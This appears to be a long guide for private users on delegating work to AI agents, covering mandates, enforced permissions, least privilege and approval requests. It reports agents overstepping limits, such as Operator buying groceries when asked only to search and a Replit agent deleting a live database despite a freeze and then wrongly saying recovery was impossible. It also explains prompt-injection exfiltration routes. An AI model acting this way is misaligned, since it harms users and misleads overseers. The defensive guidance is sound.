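The table applies the test to two invented tasks. In the first, an agent makes a restaurant reservation, and an error takes 20 minutes of phone calls to fix. In the second, it writes and sends a letter to the user's landlord about a broken heater. A serious mistake, such as a sentence that reads as if the user is giving notice to move out, could take ten hours to sort out.

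| Minutes | Restaurant booking | Letter to landlord |
|---|---|---|
| Time saved | 15 | 15 |
| Briefing | 2 | 5 |
| Checking | 1 | 5 |
| Expected cost of an error | 5% of 20 = 1 | 5% of 600 = 30 |
| Net saving | 11 | −25 |

The agent is equally reliable at the booking and the letter, and delegating either saves the same amount of time. They differ mainly in how serious an error would be. The booking would be worth delegating even if the agent got half of its bookings wrong, whereas delegating the letter breaks even only when the chance of an error falls to 1 in 120.

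Mollick's rule in One Useful Thing leaves out the damage an error does, so it would favour delegating the letter. Delegating would save about four minutes (95% of 15 minutes, minus 10 for briefing and checking).

Suppose instead that the agent only drafts the letter, and the user spends the same five minutes reading it before sending it. Leaving aside the time needed for corrections, delegating is now worthwhile if the user catches more than five-sixths of the errors. That seems achievable for a short letter about a heater, but less so for a long one about lease terms.

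The chance of an error is the hardest number to estimate. OpenAI ran Operator, without its safeguards, on 100 prompts resembling everyday use and found 13 errors that caused some nuisance. The user could have reversed eight of them within minutes. The other five were to some degree irreversible or possibly severe, and included an email to the wrong person and a medication reminder with the wrong date. Those figures are nearly two years old, and agents have improved a lot since. A user would get a better estimate from their own agent's record on similar tasks, which they can build by starting with tasks where errors do little harm.

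With a persistent agent, the user can often write one briefing for many repetitions of a task. If sorting receipts takes the user four minutes a week and checking the agent's sorting takes one, delegating saves three minutes a week, which makes up for a 20-minute briefing in seven weeks. Repetition doesn't make the letter worth delegating, because even with no briefing or checking, the expected loss from an error is twice the time saved.

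Inverted Passion's *Why AI agents aren’t adopted widely* offers a similar formula, which also subtracts "discovery" and "perceived risk". Discovery presumably means noticing that there is something to delegate. The essay argues that most tasks in personal life aren't worth delegating, while clear and repeatable professional work such as coding often is. It offers no data, but small household tasks do leave little time to save. Some harms also can't be sensibly converted into minutes, such as a stranger knowing Matt Robb's address. It is better to rule out actions that risk such harms than to guess at a number.

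### Delegation regret

In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) tested how people react when an agent handles tasks with different properties. They recruited 20 undergraduate computer science students at Virginia Tech. All had used ChatGPT, but none had used OpenClaw or a comparable agent. In sessions of about 45 minutes, each student gave OpenClaw the same five tasks and rated it after each one on scales from 1 to 5. The table shows the researchers' classification of the tasks and the students' average ratings.

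| Task | Privacy risk | Stakes | Reversible | Trust | Wish for approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition deadline in a folder | Low | Low | Yes | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | Moderate | Moderate | No | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | Low | Moderate | Yes | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | Low | Low | Yes | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which file to submit as an assignment | Moderate | High | No | 3.80 | 2.40 |

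Students trusted the agent least with the email, and their wish to approve the action first was significantly stronger for it than for any other task. OpenClaw had sent the email without showing it to them, and all 20 described this as the riskiest part. Most still found the email itself adequate or good.

Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction delegation regret, meaning that the user regrets that the agent did more than they would have authorised, even if it did the work well. It differs from disappointment at a bad result and from confusion about what a machine did. A milder form appeared in the scheduling task, where eight students were surprised that the agent had saved a file to their folder.

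However, the students had told the agent to send the email, because that was the task. One acknowledged this but still wrote that "there should exist a guardrail to prevent it from taking final actions". So people may say "send" when they mean "send once I've seen it". Users who know they do this can state that condition in the instruction.

Pochampally and colleagues suggest that irreversibility and visibility to others, rather than stakes alone, made students withdraw their trust. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks in the table. They classified the assignment check as irreversible, but the agent only recommended a file and submitted nothing, so the student could still reject its choice. The study therefore compares an agent that acts with one that advises. The email also received the lowest rating for success, 3.70 compared with at least 4.30 for the others, which may explain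 some of the lost trust. The researchers accept that their design can't separate these causes, and propose an experiment that varies reversibility and visibility independently.

The sample was small and came from one university department. Every student did the tasks in the same order, with invented documents and a test email account. The researchers expect less technical people with real accounts to object at least as strongly, which is plausible but untested. They tested only a version of OpenClaw that sends emails without a preview, so the strongest result is partly a reaction to that design. One short session can't show whether the regret fades after the agent has sent many good emails. The study measured how much the students wanted to approve actions, but not how well they would do it.

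### Writing a mandate

Once a user has decided to delegate a task, they need to tell the agent how far its authority goes. A mandate is a written statement of these limits, with six parts: the purpose, the scope, the forbidden actions, when to ask, when to stop, and an expiry date.

People leave a lot out when they speak casually. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) gives the example of "Handle my travel", which doesn't specify how much the agent may spend, which airports are acceptable, whether it may buy a non-refundable ticket, or who may see the traveller's identity documents. A human assistant would fill in many of these gaps from common sense and ask about the rest, but an agent may fill them all in without asking.

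A user in Chicago is going to a conference in Denver and has an agent that handles email and travel. The user might give it a vague mandate: "Keep on top of my email and sort out my trip to Denver in March. Keep it cheap and check with me about anything important." The following table shows how to make this mandate specific.

| Part | Repaired version | What the vague version left open |
|---|---|---|
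| Purpose | Get me to the Denver conference on 9 and 10 March 2027 without missing any of it. You are done when a flight and a hotel are confirmed and in my calendar. | Why the trip matters and what counts as finished |
| Scope | Read email from the conference, airlines and hotels, and draft replies. Search for flights and for hotels within a 20-minute walk of the venue. You may book a hotel for up to $400 in total. | Which emails, which hotels and how much money |
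| Forbidden actions | Do not send, forward or delete email. Do not buy anything non-refundable. Do not give anyone my identity documents. | Whether "keep on top of" includes replying, and whether "cheap" justifies a ticket with no refund |
| When to ask | Ask before paying for a flight, if the conference dates change, and before doing anything this mandate does not mention. | What "important" means |
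| When to stop | Stop after two failed payments, or when both bookings are confirmed. | How long to keep trying |
| Expiry | This mandate ends on 12 March 2027. | Whether the agent may still book travel in April |

The wording of the scope matters as much as the list of forbidden actions. No user can list everything an agent shouldn't do, so the repaired mandate lists what it may do and requires it to ask about the rest. *HINTBench* (2026), a benchmark of mistakes that agents make without any attacker, distinguishes two errors that users might easily confuse. If the user asks for a comparison of three hotels and the agent books one, the agent has taken a kind of action the user never authorised. If the user asks it to book a hotel within a budget and it doesn't confirm the final price, date or cancellation policy, the booking was authorised but the agent skipped a necessary step. The verbs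 "search", "draft" and "book" in the mandate address the first error, and the line about when to ask addresses the second.

Users rarely think to write stop conditions. Arora and colleagues consider them essential in the policies that developers write for agents, and suggest deadlines, limits on the number of attempts, and a level of uncertainty at which the agent gives up control. Without stop conditions, an agent whose payment fails may try another card or another website. The policies they describe also cover what the agent may remember and for how long. The Denver user might add that the agent should forget the hotel's door code after the trip.

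Users' policies sort actions into those the agent may take alone, those it may only propose, and those it may never take. The second group can easily grow too large. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) found that people chose "ask" for most of their standing rules, which only postponed the decisions. The Denver mandate avoids some of this postponement by setting the hotel budget in advance.

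A longer briefing is often worth the time. Suppose the user would need 90 minutes to arrange a trip, checking the agent's work takes 10 minutes, and a serious mistake would lose the user 300 minutes. If one minute of vague instructions leaves a 20% chance of such a mistake, the user saves 90 − 1 − 10 − 60 = 19 minutes on average. If ten minutes of writing reduces the chance to 5%, the user saves 90 − 10 − 10 − 15 = 55 minutes. These numbers are invented, and nobody seems to have measured how much a written mandate reduces a private user's errors. Arora and colleagues developed their policy format with two experienced practitioners and have not yet tested it on real systems.

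### Instructions and enforced limits

Even a good mandate is only text. The model reads it together with the task, earlier messages and any emails or web pages the agent has opened, then picks an action. That action usually complies with the mandate, but the text can't block one that doesn't.

An enforced limit acts after the model chooses an action but before the action takes effect. If the agent has no permission to send email, the attempt fails regardless of what the model has read or how it has interpreted it. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, the software enforces permission rules, while instructions in a prompt or a file affect only what the model tries to do. A user can block particular commands or deny the agent a whole tool, which also hides that tool from the model.

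The difference between prohibiting an action and withholding permission for it matters more the longer an agent runs. Suppose a model obeys a prohibition 99.5% of the time and has one opportunity a day to break it. If the days are independent, the chance of at least one violation in a year is about 84%. Prompt injection increases the risk, because hidden text in an email can cause the model to ignore a prohibition, though it can't give the model a permission it doesn't have.

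Operator's purchase of eggs is an example of a safeguard that depended on the model. Geoffrey Fowler described it in a February 2025 Washington Post article, which the NZ Herald republished. He asked Operator to find the cheapest dozen eggs that a shop would deliver and logged it in to grocery delivery services without thinking about the credit cards saved there. It found eggs for $5.99 on a site with a $20 minimum order. Fowler said it could add more eggs to check the final price, but it moved on to Instacart. He walked away from the computer, and a few minutes later his phone showed a purchase.

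The eggs cost $13.19, and delivery, fees and a tip brought the total to the $31.43 recorded in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1028*. Fowler had only asked for a search, so he had no obvious reason to forbid a purchase, and he had not done so. OpenAI's rules required Operator to ask for confirmation before buying anything, but this was a learned behaviour that the model did not always follow. In OpenAI's tests on 607 tasks, it asked for confirmation in an average of 92% of the cases that required it. OpenAI told Fowler that Operator had made a mistake and promised stricter confirmation requirements. A grocery account without a saved card would have stopped this purchase whether or not the model asked.

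In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an app with an AI agent from the coding platform Replit. He had declared a freeze on changes and repeated it many times, but the agent deleted the live database anyway. Fortune (2025) reported that the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. When questioned, the agent said that it had run unauthorised commands after database queries came back empty.

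The agent disregarded instructions that included, by SaaStr's count, eleven warnings in capital letters. The warnings were sensible, but they could not block the agent's actions. According to SaaStr, Replit had no way to enforce a freeze, so Lemkin's freeze was only an instruction. The app also used one database for both testing and live data, which SaaStr had not realised, so the agent had write access to the live data throughout. Lemkin later recovered the data, although the agent had told him that this was impossible.

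Wang and colleagues classify the Replit incident as insufficient control, because the agent did not follow a constraint, and the Operator incident as a boundary violation, because the agent turned a request for information into a purchase. The remedy for the user is similar, though, because in both cases the agent had access that the task didn't need, and only the model's behaviour could have prevented the damage.

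Replit has since replaced the instruction with an enforced limit. Each app now has separate development and production databases, and according to Replit's documentation, the agent cannot modify the production one. It can read live data in most apps, but only through a read-only copy. The agent can still affect the production database indirectly, because changes it makes to the structure of the development database carry over when the user publishes the app. Replit flags changes that could remove data and applies them only after the user approves.

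Software that enforces limits can check an amount or a recipient, but it can't easily tell whether a message hints that the seller would take $100 less. A limit can also cover less than the user thinks. Blocking one delete command doesn't necessarily stop the agent from running a script that deletes the same files. OpenClaw's documentation says its command approvals don't cover every way a program can load and run code, and it recommends isolating the agent from the rest of the computer when a strong boundary is necessary.

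Users therefore need both kinds of limit. To decide which kind each line of a mandate needs, they can ask what would happen if the agent ignored it. If the agent picked a hotel 25 minutes from the venue, the user would walk a little further, so an instruction is enough. For lines that matter more, the Denver user can withhold permission to send email, give the agent a card with a low limit, and keep passport scans out of every folder it can read. The ban on non-refundable tickets probably has to remain an instruction, but the card's low limit caps the money lost if the agent breaks it.

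### Finding out which kind of limit a product offers

The place where the user enters a limit gives a first indication of whether it is enforced. Anything written in the chat, the agent's memory or an instruction file is almost certainly just text for the model to read. A switch that grants or removes access to an account is more likely to be enforced. A limit entered on the settings page may not be enforced, because some products put a "custom instructions" box there, which the model reads like any other text.

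Users can learn more from a product's documentation by looking closely at its verbs. Replit's statement that its agent "is not able to modify" the production database describes a restriction in the software. OpenAI wrote that it aimed "to have the model ask" before important actions, which is a training goal. Words such as "should", "aims to" and "is trained to" generally indicate a training goal, the weaker kind of limit. One product can have both kinds. On certain sensitive websites, such as email services, Operator also paused automatically when the user left the page, which did not depend on the model asking.

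The user also needs to check that the limit is switched on. OpenClaw supports approval prompts for commands, but by default it runs commands on the user's computer without them. Its developers chose this default for a single, trusted user. Even specialists can be wrong about which limits are in place. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* cites an Anthropic report on tests in which models took unauthorised actions on the live internet, in some cases because the test environment was misconfigured.

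A user who is still unsure whether a limit is enforced can test it with a harmless experiment. The user removes the agent's permission to send email, then asks it to send a message to the user's own address. If the message arrives, the limit doesn't work. If the agent declines, the limit may still be only an instruction, which the model could follow today and ignore next week. The user can then tell the agent to try anyway. If the message arrives this time, the limit was only an instruction. An error from the mail service is good evidence that the limit is enforced, and so is a connection page on the email account that lists read access only. A second refusal proves little, because companies train some models to refuse even when the user insists.

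If the product offers no enforced limit, the user can often set one elsewhere. For example, the user can have a bank cap spending on a card, share a folder as read-only, or set up a separate email address that receives only the messages the agent needs. These limits stay in place even if an update changes how the agent interprets its instructions.

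## Granting permissions and keeping them current

Withholding a permission works only if the user knows what it covers. This is difficult to know because two companies check each action by different rules, and because combining permissions that are harmless alone can be dangerous.

### How a permission works

When a user connects an agent to a Gmail account, the agent's software opens a Google page, where the user logs in, reads a list of the access requested, and agrees. Google then issues an access token, a string of characters that the software stores and sends with every later request. Most large services use a standard called OAuth for this, and its main advantage is that the agent never receives the password. The token carries one or more scopes, the types of access the user agreed to, such as reading or sending mail.

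When the model picks an action, the agent's software compares it with the user's standing rules, then runs it, asks the user, or blocks it. If the action goes ahead, the software sends the request to Google with the token, and Google checks that the token is valid and that its scope covers that type of action.

Google's check still works if the agent's software is faulty, but it is crude. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) points out that the service can't distinguish between actions within the same scope. A token for sending mail allows the agent to reply to a hotel, but also to forward a bank statement to a stranger. The paper argues that finer scopes wouldn't solve this, because a scope names a type of action and can't specify which message a task calls for or who should receive it.

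Scopes can also be much wider than their names suggest. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) reports that one common type of GitHub token gives an agent about 40 tools, including 16 that can make changes, in every code repository its user can reach. Wang and colleagues describe a coding agent at a company called PocketOS that used a token issued for managing web domains. The token also allowed the agent to delete data, and the agent used it to erase the company's live database and backups in about nine seconds.

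The agent's software can check the recipient or the amount, but it also has to identify the kind of action. Ting Yan built a program for *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* that used a language model to sort tools into everyday categories such as spending and deleting. In a simulation with "never" rules, the program failed to stop 14% of the tools that belonged to a forbidden category and stopped 4% of those that didn't. Referring uncertain cases to the user cut the misses to 11% but raised needless interruptions to 7%. Yan deliberately included ambiguous tools, so the error rate in ordinary use may be lower.

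### Least privilege and expiry

Least privilege is the principle that a person or program should have only the access the job requires. Organisations with professional administrators rarely achieve it. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites one vendor's analysis in which cloud accounts used 1% of their permissions, and another analysis in which 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows had more access than they needed.

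Excess access persists partly because most people who have it never use it, so nothing goes wrong. Agents are more likely to use it. In 544 test scenarios that the same paper cites, 6 of 11 agents chose a more powerful tool than necessary over 30% of the time.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) applies least privilege at five levels. For the Denver trip, they would work like this:

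- Tools: an agent that is only comparing hotels doesn't need to see a payment tool.
- Steps: if it has a payment tool, it should use it only when the current step is a payment.
- Details: the payment should go to the chosen hotel and stay under $400.
- Data: a search of the inbox should return the booking dates rather than the whole correspondence.
- Delegation: a second agent that it asks to check flight times should not receive the card.

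A private user usually controls the first level and part of the third, and depends on the product for the rest. The paper also recommends judging such systems by how often they refuse legitimate actions and how much work they give the user, as well as by the attacks they stop. This matters to users because someone whose agent keeps failing for lack of access may well end up granting it every permission.

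Under the principle of least privilege, a permission should last only as long as it is needed. The Denver user's mandate ends on 12 March 2027, but the token will still work on 13 March. Tokens often expire on their own, but the agent's software typically renews them without the user's approval. An enforced end date stops access without relying on anyone to remember or to act in good faith. *AC4A* (2026) describes an experimental system in which the user types a request, such as access to the calendar for July, and the software drafts a matching permission for the user to check. If a product has nothing similar, the user can grant the access and, the same day, add a calendar reminder to revoke it when the mandate ends.

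### Permissions that are risky together

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, June 2025) names three abilities that are dangerous in combination: access to private data, exposure to content that strangers can write, and a way to send information out. A stranger can write text that instructs the agent to send them the private data. This kind of theft fails if any of the three abilities is missing.

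Users tend to grant permissions one at a time, so they may never consider what the permissions allow together. The following table sorts some common permissions by what each adds to the combination.

| Permission | Private data | Strangers' content | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the inbox | Yes | Yes | No |
| Send email | No | No | Yes |
| Read a folder of tax documents | Yes | Rarely | No |
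| Browse the web | No | Yes | Yes |
| Read the calendar and send invitations | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An agent that can read the inbox already has two of the three, private data and messages from strangers, because anyone can send the user an email. Permission to send email adds the third, a way to send data out. Permission to browse does too, since a web address that the agent opens can carry stolen information to whoever owns the site. If the Denver user's agent can read the inbox and search the open web for hotels, withholding permission to send email blocks only one way for data to leave. Giving the agent a separate address that receives only travel mail would help more, because there would be much less to steal.

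Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a rule for developers. Until models can reliably recognise prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of the three properties in one session, and an agent that needs all three should be supervised. Meta widens the third property to include any change the agent makes, such as a purchase. For an email assistant, it offers three ways to comply: process mail only from trusted senders, keep private data away from the agent, or have a person check any draft addressed to an untrusted recipient.

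This rule is hard to apply to persistent agents. Meta acknowledges that it doesn't easily accommodate background work, where stopping to ask a person is disruptive or ineffective. The limit applies per session, but an agent with memory can carry a stranger's text from one session into the next, so starting a new session may not remove it. Meta also warns that the rule doesn't prevent ordinary mistakes or excessive privileges. Robb's address reached a stranger through the same combination of private data, an incoming message and permission to reply, though no attacker was involved.

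Some models now resist injected instructions far better than they did when Willison wrote. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports tests that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each. With no permission checks, an average of 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, compared with 19% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The attacks had been tuned against an older Claude model, so neither figure predicts how often attacks will succeed in practice. Even a very low rate leaves some risk, because an attacker can send the same email to a million people.

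### What happened when people wrote their own rules

Standing rules ought to make permissions easier to manage, since a user who has ruled out deletions once doesn't have to refuse them again. Yan tested this in August 2026 with 113 people in the United States, recruited online, none of whom worked in the software industry. In a session of about 11 minutes, each person supervised the same simulated agent through a scripted day of 18 actions, from morning email to an airport trip to evening tidying up. The day's goals required 11 of the actions. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass, reading private messages or permanently deleting an old timesheet.

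One group approved or refused every action. In the second group, an automated reviewer allowed eight actions and passed ten to the participant, including all seven overreaching actions. Participants in the third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. Five required actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

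| | Approving every action | Automated reviewer | Own standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Approval requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Overreach approved when asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

The agent completed nearly all the required work in every group, but the people who wrote their own rules stopped the least overreach. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. These 35 participants faced 245 overreach actions. "Never" rules blocked 31, "allow" rules let 15 through, and "ask" rules sent 199 to the participants for approval. They approved 133, which made up most of the 148 overreach actions that ran.

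The popularity of "ask" can't be the whole explanation, because the first group also decided case by case and refused far more often. Selection might explain part of the difference in approvals, since someone strongly opposed to an action could block it in advance and never receive the request. But even counting those automatic blocks, the third group stopped only 97 of its 245 overreach actions. At the first group's rate, it would have stopped 146. Perhaps writing a rule made people feel already protected, but the experiment can't identify the reason. All three groups reported similar levels of control.

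Yan assigned only the first participants at random. Later recruits all joined the standing-rules group and make up 19 of its 35 members. They don't seem to have caused the result, because the gaps are slightly larger without them, though excluding them leaves only 16 people in the group. In the full sample, after adjustment for differences between actions, the standing-rules group blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the group that approved everything, and 14.5 points less than the group with the reviewer. After correction for multiple comparisons, the first gap remained statistically significant, but the second did not (p = .068).

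The participants also had no money or secrets at stake, and they may have welcomed some of the "overreach". In each group, between 84% and 100% of those asked approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which the task didn't require. But preferences don't explain all the approvals. In 56 cases, an "ask" rule led the agent to request approval for an overreach action that the participant had said before the simulation should never happen, and participants approved 24 of these requests.

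The four categories were so broad that firm rules were hard to set. "Never spend money" would have blocked the ride to the airport that the user wanted. No task that day required reading private information, so "never" would have blocked nothing, yet 23 of 35 people still chose "ask". They couldn't have known which tasks were coming, but someone who has used an agent for a month can look up which kinds of access its tasks have needed. Yan also suggests that software could propose narrower rules based on a user's past answers, such as allowing messages to one familiar recipient but still asking about new ones.

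Until products do this well, users can sensibly choose "never" for anything no current task needs, "allow" for narrow, reversible actions, and "ask" for the few cases where the answer depends on the details. Choosing "ask" for everything leads to more requests, and people get worse at answering them as the number grows.

### What products let users decide

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviews 21 proposed systems for setting an agent's permissions and reports on trials of five commercial agents in May and June 2026. The proposals generally aimed to require little work from the user, define rules precisely, and enforce them without depending on a model's judgment. None fully achieved all three aims. Only six proposals clearly let users change or revoke a permission after granting it, and two of those allowed changes only between sessions, which is a serious drawback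 for an agent that works for months.

The commercial agents were better at letting users change their minds, but they tended to offer a choice between constant approval requests and an automated reviewer that users could barely see or adjust. The Claude chatbot had three settings for each tool: "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". With "Needs approval" selected, it still created an email draft without asking, and the technical record showed that the software had marked the action as not needing approval. The user could prevent this only by disabling the tool.

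In ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode, users had to approve every action covered by a permission and could not do so in advance. Its agent mode, which operated a remote browser, had no permission settings that Michael and Roesner could find, and it opened Gmail freely. In Claude Cowork, a desktop agent, users could not revoke access to a folder once they had granted it. New sessions started without the permission, but an old session kept it and could use it again if the user returned to it. The only remedies Michael and Roesner found were the operating system's controls, where these existed, and uninstalling the app.

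These observations were made from outside closed products, and the products have since changed. Muse and Grok Bot came out after the walkthroughs, and Anthropic announced in October that an automated reviewer would become the default in most Claude apps. Users still have reason not to rely on a label such as "Needs approval" until they have seen the agent stop and ask.

### Letting software predict the user's choices

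Software can also save users work by learning what they would choose. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 203 people to train an imaginary assistant by deciding which personal data it could share with which tools. Participants could choose to share always, share once, refuse once or never share. The researchers' model used a person's earlier answers and those of similar people to predict "always" and "never" decisions with 85.1% accuracy.

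This accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, because 5,244 of the 7,563 decisions in the test were to share, so a program that shared everything would have been right 69% of the time. The test also left out answers that applied only once, which are presumably the harder cases. The model granted about 15% of the requests that people had refused. When the researchers kept only its most confident predictions, accuracy rose to 94.4%, but these covered just a quarter of the requests.

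People's choices are also a doubtful model to imitate. Nearly all participants (97%) shared data that a task didn't need at least once. When they mistakenly believed such data was necessary, they shared it 78% of the time, so even perfect predictions of their choices would reproduce a good deal of oversharing.

Wu and colleagues also examined how participants responded when the assistant made mistakes. In a quarter of the permission questions, it asked for unnecessary data as well as what it needed. When the requests contained these mistakes, 25.6% of participants never chose "always share", compared with 17.2% when the requests were correct. The share who chose "never share" at least once rose from 68.0% to 78.8%.

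"Always share" may have dropped partly because people saw fewer faulty requests and so had fewer chances to choose it. But fewer chances should also have reduced "never share", which rose instead, so people probably did become more cautious. The period after a mistake could therefore be a good time to reconsider an agent's access, although only if the user notices the mistake.

### How grants outlive their purpose

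A user grants access when they want a task done, and refusing would stop the task. Nothing similar prompts them to revoke the access afterwards. *When Consent Outlives Context* (2026) examined eight agents in commercial use and found that a permission can remain exploitable after the situation that justified it has changed. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, recommends that permission systems separate what an agent may do from what the user has asked it to do.

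An agent can also gain a person's access without anyone deciding to grant it. In December 2025, engineers at Amazon's cloud division let the company's coding agent, Kiro, change a system that customers use to track their costs. According to a Financial Times report summarised by Reuters, Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the resulting interruption lasted 13 hours. Wang and colleagues classify the case as an incident of overextended authority because Kiro inherited elevated access that an engineer held for their own job. They write that this let it bypass a requirement that two people approve changes to live systems.

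Amazon denies that AI caused the outage. It blames a misconfigured role, and in a statement quoted by The Stack it said the engineer's role had "broader permissions than expected". It says the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand, and stresses that the outage affected one service in one of 39 regions. Amazon also says it added mandatory peer review for access to live systems after the outage, so it is unclear how firm the earlier two-person requirement was.

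The two accounts differ on the cause, but both describe access that was wider than the job required. The same problem can arise at home when an agent runs on the user's own computer under the user's login. Unless something isolates the agent, it can open every file and saved account that the user can, even though the user never granted access to any of them individually.

Standing rules also accumulate. Anthropic reported that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting the agent run some commands without asking. It also reported that 5% allowed any command, while another 43% had rules nearly as broad. A typical example allows any command that starts with "python". Although this rule names only one program, Python can run whatever code the agent writes, including code that deletes files or sends them elsewhere.

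Anthropic doesn't make clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those who had written a rule. If they are shares of all users, almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote one that removed most of the protection. The share was growing by about one percentage point a week. The users were mostly programmers, who should understand such a rule better than most people. Anthropic cited these figures to support its automated reviewer, which ignores the broadest rules but leaves them in the settings file, so they apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode.

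### A periodic review

Users can keep permissions current by regularly listing them, checking whether each is still needed, revoking those that aren't and narrowing the others. No study seems to have measured how well this works for users of personal agents. A review is worth doing when a task ends, after a mistake, after a major product update, and at least once a month. The growth in Claude Code's broad rules suggests that once a year would be too infrequent.

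The user's list of the agent's permissions has to cover more than the agent's settings page. Connected accounts usually appear both there and on each service's connected-apps page, and the two may not match. The user should also list standing rules, saved cards and logins, shared folders, and old sessions that might still have access.

To check whether the agent needs a permission, the user asks which current task would fail without it. The action log can help by showing when the agent last used it. If the answer is still unclear, the user can usually remove the permission and see what breaks, because granting it again takes a minute. This is a bad idea for tasks whose failure would be silent and expensive, such as paying an insurance premium.

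On 13 March, the day after the Denver mandate ends, the user might review the agent's permissions and find an "always allow" rule that they created by clicking the wrong button when approving the flight.

| Access | Original purpose | Needed now? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the whole inbox | Find conference and airline emails | Only for future trips | Replace with a separate travel address |
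| Card with a $400 limit | Book the hotel | No | Remove the card |
| "Always allow" purchases from the airline | Buy one flight | No | Delete the rule |
| Edit the calendar | Add the bookings | Yes, for weekly planning | Keep, but turn off invitations to others |
| Browse the web | Search for hotels | Yes, for other errands | Keep |

Narrowing a permission means keeping only the useful part, for example by allowing the agent to read but not edit, to open one folder instead of all of them, or to have access until a set date instead of indefinitely. Vogel (2026), in *Your AI assistant is acting in your name. Who signed off?*, argues that permission to read an inbox should never automatically include permission to send from it. The user should then review the remaining permissions together. In the example, the calendar and browser together still give the agent private data, content from strangers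 and a way to send data out. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the calendar contains. Someone who records medical appointments there might give the agent a second calendar without them.

It's best to revoke access at the service as well as in the agent, because the service can then refuse the token no matter what the agent's software does. In *AC4A*, deleting a permission doesn't end access that another permission also covers, and the user has to spot the overlap.

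As Bagheri warned, disconnecting an account doesn't remove what the agent has already read. Norton's *Is Instinct safe to use?* recounts how the podcast host Claire Vo disconnected Instinct, a personal assistant, from her Google account and received a summary of her emails three hours later. The connection was gone, but Instinct had kept copies of her messages and could still search them. A user who wants such copies removed has to delete them separately, if the product allows it. The user can then check by asking the agent about an old email that was only in the disconnected account.

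## Answering approval requests, and leaving them to an automated reviewer

Even after a user has limited an agent's permissions to what its tasks need, some actions still need approval each time. The Denver user's agent, for example, has to ask before it pays for a flight. The user can answer such requests personally or leave them to an automated reviewer. People answer poorly when requests come often, and reviewers now do much better at spotting plainly dangerous actions. But a reviewer has little information to judge by when an action is wrong only because this particular user wouldn't want it.

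### What a good answer requires

An approval request usually names one action. To answer it well, the user has to understand what the action will do, what data it will use, whether the task calls for it, and what effect it will have when combined with the agent's earlier actions.

When answering an approval request, users most easily overlook the agent's earlier actions. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that reconciles a company's supplier invoices. Its user has told it to give the outside auditor "summary totals only". The agent reads a vendor's note containing a prompt injection and copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks to send the file to the auditor. The user has already approved the recipient and the tool, and the file name is ordinary, so only the file's history shows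 that sending it would break the user's rule.

Many requests also don't show what the action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 incident reports, of which 31 involved requests that displayed a command but not its effect on the user's files. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" doesn't show what the script will do. A personal agent's request to "update calendar event" might likewise not mention that twelve guests will get an email about the change.

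*Let the Agent Do It?* surveyed 107 software practitioners about how they handle requests. About 48% said they read them carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve by default. 77% said they take more care when the agent wants to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% when they didn't expect the request. These habits are sensible, but a user who has them might still miss the problem with report.csv, because they were expecting the agent to send the auditor a file.

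Refusing a request also takes some thought, because the agent may look for another way to reach the same goal. One interviewee refused several requests from a coding agent, which then stopped asking and continued by a different route. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new route respected the refusals. A user who objects to the whole approach should click "Deny" and also tell the agent what it must not do, for example "Don't share invoice rows outside the company in any form".

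### How attention wears off

Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that sets in when people face one request after another. Repeated browser warnings were already known to have a similar effect. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users approve 97% of single permission requests. This doesn't prove that they are careless, since most of the commands are probably safe and an attentive user might approve nearly all of them too.

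A better test is to slip in a command that nobody should approve. In August 2026, Anthropic reported an experiment of this kind with 1,053 paid professional testers. A research vendor ran it in a coding environment built for the study. The testers knew the vendor was evaluating them but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. Approving it did not run anything dangerous.

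Only 143 of the 1,053 testers (13.6%) refused the command they were asked to approve. Claude Code's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers refused just six of the 116 commands it missed, so adding their checks to the reviewer's would have raised the total detection rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Testers also caught fewer of the dangerous commands later in a session, about 5% after 50 or more requests compared with about 17% early on. Each tester saw only one such command, so these figures compare different people, and those who clicked fastest may have been more likely to reach 50 requests. Fatigue can't fully explain the missed commands, because testers approved about five out of six even early on. Some probably didn't understand what they were reading.

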